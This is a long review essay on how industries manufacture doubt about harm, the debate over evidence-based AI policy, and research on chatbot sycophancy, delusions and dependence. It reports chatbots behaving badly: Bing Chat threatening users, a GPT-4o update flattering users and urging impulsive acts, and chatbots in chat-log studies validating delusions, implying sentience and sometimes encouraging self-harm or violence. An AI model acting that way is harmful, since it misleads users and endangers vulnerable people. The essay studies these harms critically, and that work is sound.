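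Consultants have since made a business of delaying the recognition of harm. Michaels (2020), in *Science for Sale*, lists their methods, including front groups with neutral-sounding names and literature reviews that give little weight to unwelcome studies. The cleverest method is re-analysis, in which a consultant obtains the data from a finished study and changes the assumptions until the effect disappears. Tobacco companies wanted this kind of re-analysis for studies that found about 25 percent more lung cancer among non-smokers married to smokers.

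A small effect is easy to hide by redefining who counts as exposed. Suppose a study compares 1,000 exposed people, 50 of whom have a disease, with 1,000 unexposed people, 40 of whom have it. The relative risk is 1.25. If a new definition of exposure moves 300 typical members of each group into the other, the counts become 47 and 43, and the relative risk falls to about 1.09, too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. Creating a false effect this way is much harder, because shuffling people between two groups with the same disease rate would seldom produce a difference.

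Consultants can also revise the estimate of past exposure. Turner & Newall told Peto that dust in some jobs had averaged as much as 26 fibres per cubic centimetre as late as 1972, while he believed the average since 1931 had never exceeded 15. The higher figure made the legal limit of 2 look safer, because it implied that the deaths had been caused by exposure at 13 times the limit rather than 7.5 times. A 1968 paper on the same factory had reported no level above 8. Internal records do contain much higher readings, so the company's later claim may have been closer to the truth than the published one, but the company made it when high numbers had become useful to its case.

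Michaels concedes that studies by product-defence firms are not always wrong, but he still thinks regulators should discard reviews by people whose business is to supply the conclusions a sponsor needs. That rule makes sense for such firms, but it should not extend to all research that depends on a company, because who can stop publication matters more than who pays. The wider rule would throw out Doll's 1955 paper, which used Turner & Newall's records at the company's invitation and was the best evidence on lung cancer that Britain had.

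### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, see the tobacco tactic at work in debates about regulating AI. They do not object to evidence. They object to postponing rules that would produce evidence on the ground that there is not enough of it yet. A government that acts only on existing findings, they argue, will neglect whatever researchers find hard to study or have little reason to study. They name six biases:

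| Bias | Example |
|---|---|
| Companies disclose selectively | Microsoft published no report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023 |
| Some effects are easier to measure | Developers can train out open prejudice, but subtler associations remain |
| Familiar dangers get more attention | The *Challenger* space shuttle flew nine times before it exploded |
| Researchers resemble one another | Western researchers may overlook caste and religious conflict in India |
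| The field values performance | 100 influential papers stressed it far more than users' rights |
| Companies do much of the research | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 contributors to a leading 2023 conference |

The second bias matters most for slow-building harms, because they seldom appear in a single reply and a researcher may have to follow users for a year to find them. The *Challenger* example fits these harms less well, because a shuttle explosion is an obvious failure.

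Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring packets to list ingredients is process regulation. They argue that ignorance can justify delaying a ban but is a reason to pass process rules now. They propose fifteen such rules, including independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and regular reports on a system's effects after release. When they compared six countries and the European Union in February 2025, only the EU required these post-release reports.

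Lawyers advise companies to be careful about what staff write down, because an engineer's email about a defect may later sway a jury. A company with no duty to document dangers is legally safer if it doesn't record them. Turner & Newall's managers wrote freely for decades, so historians could reconstruct what they did. A company that has learned from such cases may leave far fewer records.

Casper and colleagues treat the drawbacks of process rules as slight. They answer the objections that such rules would burden developers and lead to stricter rules, but they don't address privacy. Monitoring people's dependence on chatbots means studying their private conversations for months, and some users would reasonably refuse.

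Their main target is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, who wanted strong evidence before governments adopted policies that would be hard to reverse. Five of the seventeen, including Meta's vice president for AI research, had company ties that the article did not disclose. A note added in October 2024 said several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name the companies.

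In July 2025 the same seventeen and three others published a fuller position, with a list of company ties. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used calls for evidence to justify inaction. They also wanted governments to make large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, to monitor harms after release, and to protect outside researchers from legal threats. The two camps now want much the same rules for generating evidence.

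They still differ over restrictions. Supporters of evidence-based policy ask for the marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to that of existing technology. This is a sensible test for a weapons recipe that anyone can find with a search engine. Marginal risk is harder to estimate for a companion chatbot, because it depends on what the user would otherwise have done, which might be seeing friends for one teenager and sitting alone for another.

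In *Governing Robophobia*, Perault and Woods (2024) argue that policymakers are biased against AI. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in Arizona, the governor stopped the tests, but he changed nothing in response to the more than a thousand deaths that human drivers caused in the state that year. Perault and Woods want governments to weigh benefits alongside harms, run trials and publish the data. Perault discloses in his byline that he is head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with large stakes in AI.

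Their point about baselines is sound, and a regulator who counted only the harms from chatbots would make the governor's mistake. But road deaths are easy to count, whoever was driving, and their evidence on chatbots is of a different kind. They cite an experiment in which AI-written messages made recipients feel more "heard" than messages from people did, as long as the recipients did not know the source. The experiment measured a feeling after one message, so it cannot show whether a person is better or worse off after a year of such messages.

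### What documents show about technology companies

*Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) also draws the parallel with tobacco. It cites a 2020 study which found that, at a handful of prestigious universities, 88 percent of academics in AI and 97 percent of those in ethics had at some time taken money from or worked for large technology companies. These figures measure how widespread the ties are, not whether anyone changed a result because of them, and they count a scientist with one small grant the same as one whose laboratory depends on the money.

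The closest documented parallel to Rochdale comes from social media. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook, ran a study called Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen. According to a filing by American school districts that became public in November 2025, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the result. The filing quotes an employee who compared keeping quiet to what tobacco companies had done. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

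Both sides therefore agree that Meta had the finding and dropped the study, but they disagree about why. The method did have a weakness, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have reported the benefits they expected. But that year a team led by the economist Hunt Allcott published a similar experiment with a four-week break, and it also found a small improvement in well-being. Meta could have published its own result and explained the flaws.

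The record for chatbots is thinner and consists mostly of allegations. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, claim in their lawsuit that OpenAI cut short the safety testing of the model he used. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed to settle several lawsuits by families, so no trial will make internal documents public in those cases. *Wired* reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. OpenAI disputed this.

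OpenAI has also subpoenaed nonprofit groups that had criticized it, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. The groups called this intimidation, while OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was funding them. The public record does not establish OpenAI's motive.

The industry's political spending is much easier to establish. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour light regulation and oppose those who do not. This spending shows what the donors want from lawmakers. It differs from manufactured doubt, which works only when the audience takes it for independent science.

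OpenAI, however, has volunteered some evidence of possible harm from its products, while Turner & Newall volunteered nothing comparable about mesothelioma. OpenAI published an account of how it came to release an overly flattering model in 2025, and later estimated how many of its users show signs of distress or heavy emotional reliance. It also worked with MIT researchers on a study in which heavier users were lonelier. Critics now cite all of this against the company.

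Hiscott acknowledges that the tobacco analogy has limits, because some AI leaders talk openly about the dangers of what they are building. She offers the cynical explanation that a company can make itself look indispensable by stressing how hard the danger is to manage. That may explain speeches about catastrophe, but it is a less convincing reason to publish figures on distressed customers, which mainly help plaintiffs and regulators.

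No public document shows an AI company suppressing a finding of slow-building harm from a chatbot. This is only mildly reassuring, because the attempt to suppress Doll's paper stayed hidden for about thirty years, and ChatGPT has been public only since November 2022.

### Telling an honest request from a delaying one

In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 2024 a group of representatives opposed a California AI bill, arguing in part that the evidence did not yet justify its precautions. Casper and colleagues print the two statements side by side, with the topics removed, and ask readers to guess which is which. The difficulty of telling them apart shows that a reasonable-sounding request for evidence can serve a bad cause, but it does not show that the representatives were doing what the tobacco industry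 did.

Early studies of any slow-building harm really are small, short and open to other explanations, so someone who wants the truth and someone who wants ten more years of sales can make the same accurate criticisms. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later broke with the company, called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" goes too far, because weak evidence does sometimes mislead, as the recoded death certificates of cotton workers had done.

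How a company handles its own data is more revealing. A company that honestly doubts a finding has good reason to let outsiders examine its records, since the records might prove it right. Outside access matters more with chatbots than it did with asbestos, because the company's servers hold both the exposure data (who used the system, and how much) and some of the first signs of harm. Selikoff could get his list of workers from a union, but chatbot users have no union, so researchers without company data have to ask volunteers for their conversation histories.

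Paying for independent research is also a good sign, provided that the company gives up power over publication. Turner & Newall paid for research but kept that power. Under a contract that gave the company thirty days to correct factual errors and no further say, Peto's 1978 article would have had the same data without months of negotiation over its text.

A company's commitment is hardest to fake when it states its threshold for evidence in advance. In the campaigns Michaels describes, industries kept raising their demands, from proof of harm to proof of enough harm. Britain's Industrial Injuries Advisory Council, by contrast, publishes its usual requirement of a doubled risk, so claimants can see what evidence they lack. A published threshold can still cause long delays, as it did for coke workers with lung cancer, but nobody can quietly raise it once the evidence arrives.

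AI companies and their critics have mostly avoided such commitments about slow-building harms. The 2024 article on evidence-based policy set four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks and research on the marginal risk of each. Casper and colleagues object that these are so vague that existing work arguably meets them already. An opponent of regulation could as easily argue that no work ever will. Casper and colleagues' own fifteen proposals contain no threshold for restricting a product either.

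A company could make a more specific, usable promise, such as limiting long sessions for teenagers if two independent year-long trials found that such limits reduced dependence by an agreed amount. Before the first participant enrolled, it would have to settle how dependence would be measured and how large the effect must be. The critics could then say in advance what result would lead them to drop the claim.

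## What is known about the harm that sycophantic chatbots do?

Chatbots flatter people largely because of how companies train them. After a language model has learned from a huge body of text, its developer gives it prompts, scores the replies, and adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some of the scores reflect human approval, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like being agreed with, so a reply that takes the user's side often scores better than one that says the user is wrong. Over many rounds, this training makes the model agree too readily, even if nobody at the company wanted it to.

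### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and had made other changes too. Each change had looked like an improvement when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

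OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The company released the model because those users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Measuring whether users like a model is unlikely to reveal sycophancy, because sycophancy makes them like it more.

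According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published around the time of the withdrawal, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. So the update probably reached a very large number of people, but only for a few days, and neither statement measures its effect on them. The withdrawal did not end sycophancy in ChatGPT, because researchers found plenty of it in a version of GPT-4o from five months before the update.

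### How often chatbots take the user's side

Earlier studies had mostly tested whether a chatbot would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured "social sycophancy," in which the chatbot affirms the user's actions or self-image. A chatbot can do this even while contradicting the user, as when a man writes that he thinks he did something wrong and it replies that he did what was right for him.

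They put three kinds of material to eleven models:

| Material | Items | Models affirmed the user | People affirmed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 48 points more often than people | 39% |
| Quarrels in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements describing harmful or dishonest acts | 6,560 | 47% | No comparison |

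The paper's headline figure is that the models affirmed users 49 percent more often than people did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, since a percentage increase can't be calculated from a rate of zero. For the requests for advice, that would mean the models approved about 87 percent of the time and people 39 percent.

The Decoder, a technology news site, gives an example from the study. Someone had hung a bag of rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins, and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

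The methods are set out more fully by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, another model sorted the replies, and the rate was calculated as

affirming replies ÷ (affirming replies + disapproving replies).

The researchers left out replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, this left 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice, so the rate describes only the minority of replies in which a chatbot took a side. They report that with the other replies counted, the models still affirmed users far more than people did.

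The result for the Reddit quarrels is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models had to choose between two verdicts and the researchers had picked only posts whose writers the forum had condemned. Choosing verdicts at random would also have cleared half of the writers. The figure shows that the models often disagreed with the forum, but the comparison on open requests for advice is better evidence that they lean towards the user.

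The eleven models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven whose weights anyone can download. The researchers tested them between March and August 2025, and companies have released newer models since.

### What one conversation does

To test whether this affects people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a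 chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as either reasonable and justified or the opposite.

Participants then rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologize, put things right or change their behaviour. The table shows how the people who received the flattering replies differed from those who received the critical ones:

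| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, supposed author varied | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use, presumably because people hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. There the flattered group rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and half a point lower on willingness to make amends. In messages that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one.

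Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot 6 to 9 percent more, and were about 13 percent more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". A warm tone did not change how much a reply swayed their judgment of the quarrel. Believing that an AI had written the reply did not change this either, although participants said they trusted the AI less than a human adviser. A label reminding users that they are talking to a machine would therefore probably do little to protect them.

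The researchers assigned people to the two kinds of reply at random, so the replies must have caused the difference. But the experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to interpret replies meant to be neutral as approval. The difference therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism, and nobody can say how much is due to each. In the live chats, the critical chatbot criticized everyone, whatever they had done. Some participants had probably behaved well, and for them the flattering chatbot may have given the better answer.

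The experiments also measured what people felt and intended within minutes of a single exposure, as if Merewether had examined asbestos spinners at the end of their first shift. The half-point drop in willingness to apologize might disappear by the next morning. If someone consults the chatbot after every quarrel for a year, the effect might grow, or they might learn to discount its praise. The experiments cannot show which of these happens, and they did not measure whether anyone actually apologized or lost a friend. The claim in the paper's title that sycophancy "promotes dependence" rests on participants' trust and stated willingness to return, which fall well short of emotional dependence.

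### People who became delusional

The gravest harm researchers have linked to sycophancy is delusion, a belief that a person holds on to despite contrary evidence. Journalists have popularized the term "AI psychosis" for cases where someone develops delusions while using a chatbot intensively. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, points out that this is not an established diagnosis and that the published cases cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

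Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 95 came from the people affected and 90 from others, mostly relatives and partners. Clinicians working in pairs judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. Of those 102, 47 described a person who believed the AI was conscious, and 50 described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Across all 185 reports, 57 percent mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, 17 percent mentioned the loss of a job, and four reports described a death by suicide.

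The median length of chatbot use was 12 months, which the researchers take as a sign that the risk may emerge over sustained use. But only 64 reports gave this figure, and it covers the whole period of use, not just the time before the first symptom, so it is not a latency. Subtracting the median duration of symptoms, which was four months in the 84 reports that gave one, would not give a latency either, because the two medians come from different sets of reports. Many people who use chatbots without trouble may also have used them for a year.

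These reports can't establish how often chatbots do harm. People filled in the form because they already believed that a chatbot had done harm, and nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many equally heavy users stayed well. The "almost half" figure is also uncertain, because the accounts were short and a chatbot may have validated a belief without the writer mentioning it. In 29 percent of the reports, the two clinicians disagreed about whether delusions were present, and a third had to decide. Morrin and colleagues call the findings "preliminary signal detection".

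Chat logs record what the chatbot wrote. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues obtained the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 categories of message and used another AI model to sort the messages into them. The model's classifications matched the researchers' majority judgment on 78 percent of a sample.

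The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or his ideas in 37.5 percent of its messages. It told one user that his insight was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". It implied that it was sentient in about a fifth of its messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. Such messages might keep people talking, or people who are already attached might both write them and talk for longer.

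The researchers found 69 messages in which a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 percent. Another 82 messages expressed violent thoughts towards others. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts, 33 percent and 17 percent. The 33 percent figure is probably right, because 17 percent is also the paper's figure for how often the chatbot discouraged violence.

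The paper also reports sycophancy inconsistently, as more than 70 percent of the chatbot's messages in one place and more than 80 percent in another. Both figures include messages that only summarize what the user has just said, which a good therapist does too. More seriously, the study has no comparison group of the kind the bronchitis pensioners provided in the mustard gas study. If GPT-4o flattered users who came to no harm just as often, the sycophancy in these 19 logs would not explain why these people became delusional and others did not.

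The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so we can't tell how common delusions are from the fact that all 19 users had them. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, so the same people may appear among the 185 reports, and the two studies do not independently confirm each other. Neither looks like company research, though. Two of the clinicians behind the reports have OpenAI funding for other work, and the chat-log team received a gift from the company, but both groups published findings that OpenAI probably did not welcome.

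Researchers can use hospital records to look for harm without relying on people to come forward. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region of Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, the search also covered misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and identified 38 patients whom chatbot use seemed to have harmed. The most common harm was worsened delusions, found in 11 of the 38.

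The ratio of 38 to 54,000, about 1 in 1,400, isn't a rate of harm either. A case could be counted only if a patient mentioned a chatbot and a staff member thought it worth writing down, so the true number is probably higher. Mentions rose over time, partly because staff became more aware of the technology. Some patients also seemed to use chatbots constructively, to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

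### Estimates of how common it is

Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes a survey in which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate the rate of AI psychosis. He asked his readers to take part without telling them the subject, and 4,156 responded. The main question was whether they or anyone close to them, meaning family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis. If each response covered about 150 people, the survey covered about 623,400. Respondents reported 77 cases, or about 1 in 8,000. Chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so Alexander treated this as a yearly figure and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

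He then looked at the 60 cases that respondents had described clearly enough and that seemed relevant:

| Description of the case | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had another major risk factor, such as drug use | 19 |
| Picked up strange ideas but otherwise stayed mostly normal | 16 |
| Became fully psychotic with no known risk factor | 6 |

Counting only the last group, a tenth of the cases, he arrived at a strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year.

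As a check, Alexander asked how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin or were called Michael, and the answers came close to the known rates. This suggests that people can count their acquaintances fairly well, but they may not know what those acquaintances discuss with chatbots. The strict estimate also rests on only six cases, a count that could easily arise by chance if the expected number were anywhere from about 2 to 13. Alexander offers his figures only as a rough guide to scale, and they are reasonable for that purpose.

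OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates from the company's own data that about 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI was then claiming 800 million weekly users, which would make about 560,000 people.

The 0.07 percent figure does not measure harm done by ChatGPT, because some people are psychotic or manic in any given week and many of them use ChatGPT. False alarms also matter, as OpenAI acknowledges. If its system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percent. The figure also cannot be compared with Alexander's, because it covers everyone who shows signs in a given week, while his counts new cases over a year.

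### Which came first, the illness or the chatbot?

A man who is becoming manic may sleep two hours a night and want to talk at four in the morning, when only a chatbot is available. His heavy use would then be an early sign of the illness rather than its cause. Bradford Hill warned of this difficulty with temporality, the question of which came first.

The most direct evidence comes from Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, who surveyed American adults aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. They had usable answers from 952 people, 846 of whom had used generative AI. A standard questionnaire, which screens for early symptoms but cannot diagnose anyone, placed 241 of these users at elevated risk of psychosis:

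| Use of AI | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Several times a day | 22% | 10% |
| Six or more conversations on a day of use | 18% | 9% |
| Typical session over 30 minutes | 13% | 10% |
| Regards an AI as a therapist | 46% | 22% |

The difference in session length could easily be due to chance, although the paper's abstract lists it among the findings. The other differences are too large to be easily explained by chance. People at elevated risk were also about three times as likely to agree that AI can reveal that they are special, unique or powerful.

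These figures fit the reverse-causation objection well, but they would fit about as well if heavy use brought on symptoms, or if loneliness led to both. Buck and Maheux questioned everyone only once and do not claim to know the direction of causation. They also found that people who had used AI scored about the same for psychosis risk as people who never had. This counts against the idea that chatbots push large numbers of ordinary users towards psychosis, but it does not rule out a rare harm, because a few severe cases would barely change an average and only 106 people in the sample had never used AI.

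In some cases the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already being treated for psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with an AI. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the main cause. Of the 60 people in Alexander's survey, 38 had an earlier psychotic illness or a major risk factor. A third of the 185 reports mentioned previous mental illness.

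A chatbot can still harm someone who was already ill. If a person with a mild delusion becomes convinced of it, stops taking medication and ends up in hospital, he has been harmed, even if he would have had some symptoms anyway. Greenland and Robins made a similar point about workers who became ill sooner because of an exposure. Alexander thinks the user and the chatbot often influence each other. The user suggests an odd idea, the chatbot repeats it in a slightly stronger form, and this continues until the user is certain. He compares this to a rare condition in which an isolated person comes to share the delusions of the one person he lives with, and usually recovers once the two are separated. The experiments on quarrels give this some support, because they show that a flattering chatbot can make people more sure of themselves within eight exchanges. But the participants came from the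 general public and the experiments dealt with everyday disputes, so it is still a guess that delusions grow in the same way.

The timing of cases could be another clue. In most of the 86 reports to the support group that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI released its sycophantic update and also let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. The update was in use for only a few days, so it can hardly explain six months of cases by itself. The greater use of memory might have contributed, but so might the growing number of users. The group stopped collecting these reports in early February, so people who became ill late in the year had little time to send one, and the apparent fall in cases after September does not prove that the danger had passed.

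Settling the question would require following people from before they became ill. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* describes research of roughly this kind. The researchers surveyed the same people repeatedly to imitate a clinical trial and found no evidence that regular AI use causes depression. Delusions are much rarer than depression. At Alexander's looser rate, researchers who followed 100,000 people for a year would expect about ten cases, too few to show reliably whether heavy users had twice the risk of light ones. A smaller group could be enough if its members were already at elevated risk, but the result might not apply to anyone else.

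### Have newer models improved?

By OpenAI's own measurements, its newer models handle difficult mental-health conversations better. The company reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 behaved as it wanted in 92 percent of more than 1,000 such conversations, compared with 27 percent for the GPT-5 of two months earlier. Clinicians who judged the replies found 39 percent fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. Because OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and ran the automated scoring, it is safer to rely on the smaller improvement that the clinicians found.

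In a study published in March 2026, Elaine Shen and colleagues tested several versions of ChatGPT with prompts that someone with psychosis might write. Every version gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable in medicine, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*.

*DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, tests how chatbots behave in long conversations with vulnerable people, which general collections of chat logs do not capture well. A model may reject a delusion in a single message but go along with it after several hundred. Users in the chat-log study had exchanged about 20,000 messages each on average.

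## What is known about dependence on AI, emotional and practical?

Estimates of how many people are dependent on AI differ more than a hundredfold. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15 percent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) cites a study of Chinese adolescents that classed 17 percent as dependent on AI at first and 24 percent a semester later. About a quarter of the teenagers had dropped out of the study by then, so the rise may partly reflect which students remained.

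The two figures measure different things. OpenAI looked in conversations for signs that attachment was coming at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or duties, a much narrower test than most questionnaires apply. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15 percent would still be about 1.2 million people. Like the company's figure for psychosis, this one includes some false alarms and does not show that ChatGPT caused the problem. It also covers only a single week, so it cannot show whether the attachment persisted, as dependence by definition does.

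### What the questionnaires measure

Vasiliu counts at least seven questionnaires for problematic chatbot use. Researchers took much of the wording from work on other subjects. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* adapts a smartphone addiction scale, with statements such as "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence". *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* adapts a scale for emotional dependence on a partner, with AI in place of the partner. The scale in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* also covers practical reliance, so a student scores higher for agreeing with "I delegate almost all my academic tasks to AI". That student may be learning very little, but she isn't necessarily emotionally attached to AI.

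The items within each of these questionnaires tend to agree with one another. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* reports that the usual measure of this agreement is between 0.87 and 0.92 for widely used scales, where 1 would be perfect. But items can agree without measuring dependence, and the same review warns that the scales measure overlapping but different things. At least one of them, the eight-item scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, has no clinical cut-off, so a high score shows that a student is more dependent than her classmates but not that she has a problem.

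Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, found similar confusion in 37 studies of problematic AI use. Some researchers treated dependence and addiction as synonyms, while others insisted they were different. One team that set out to study problematic use studied plagiarism and cheating instead. More than half the studies were of college or university students. Most questioned people only once, so those studies can't show whether loneliness leads to dependence or the other way round.

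Researchers also disagree about whether to call it addiction. Vasiliu reserves the word for people who lose control, need more and more, suffer withdrawal and carry on despite the consequences. He describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on the same idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly characters and ruled out romance, and he gradually improved over ten days. When the maker of Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role play, users reported grief and distress, which Vasiliu compares to withdrawal. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) found many accounts of relapse and failed attempts to stop in 2,428 posts on two Reddit forums. One of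 the forums is for people who already consider themselves addicted, so although the posts show that some users report these problems, they can't be used to estimate how many do.

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, repeat other researchers' warning that the language of drug addiction can lead people to treat ordinary habits as a disease. The developers of the LLM-D12 scale tried to avoid this. The scale measures practical reliance and emotional attachment and, as *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version* (2026) explains, does not require the relapse and total loss of control that clinical addiction tests measure. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026) adds that dependence on a language model need not mean that anything is wrong. This is a sensible way to measure reliance, but it means a high score is not evidence of harm.

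Milton and colleagues also asked 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 whether they felt dependent, and 74 agreed. Yet on average they disagreed with the statements in the existing dependence scales. Milton and colleagues argue that the scales may miss what dependence on a chatbot is like, but people may also call themselves dependent when they only mean that they use something a lot. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. Of the fifteen design features in the survey, only the chatbot's validation of users' thoughts and feelings clearly distinguished the 74 from the other respondents, so sycophancy is a possible mechanism.

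The 74 typically used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week, but the length of a sitting did not distinguish the two groups. Heavy use is different from dependence, as the WHO recognized with gaming disorder. A translator may consult a chatbot sixty times a day and never think of it on holiday, while a teenager who uses one for only half an hour each night may be unable to give it up, even though he has stopped seeing his friends.

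### Three randomized trials

Exposure is common. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which a third of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. Experiments are needed to show whether this use changes people, and they must run for a long time to show whether the change lasts and does harm.

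Kirk and colleagues ran one such experiment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another, by MIT and OpenAI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues instead had people give up AI, in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026).

| Trial | Participants | Length | What the researchers assigned at random | Amount of use |
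|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 28 days | Text or one of two voice styles; personal, impersonal or free topics | 5.3 minutes a day on average |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | 4 weeks | How far the chatbot sought a relationship; emotional or political topics; memory of earlier chats | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 American ChatGPT users | 2 weeks | Giving up AI for 14 days or for 1 day | At least 15 minutes a day beforehand |

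In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than people who spent less, even after the researchers allowed for differences at the start. Although the trial was randomized, this result, its best known, is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. Someone having a bad month may well have talked for longer.

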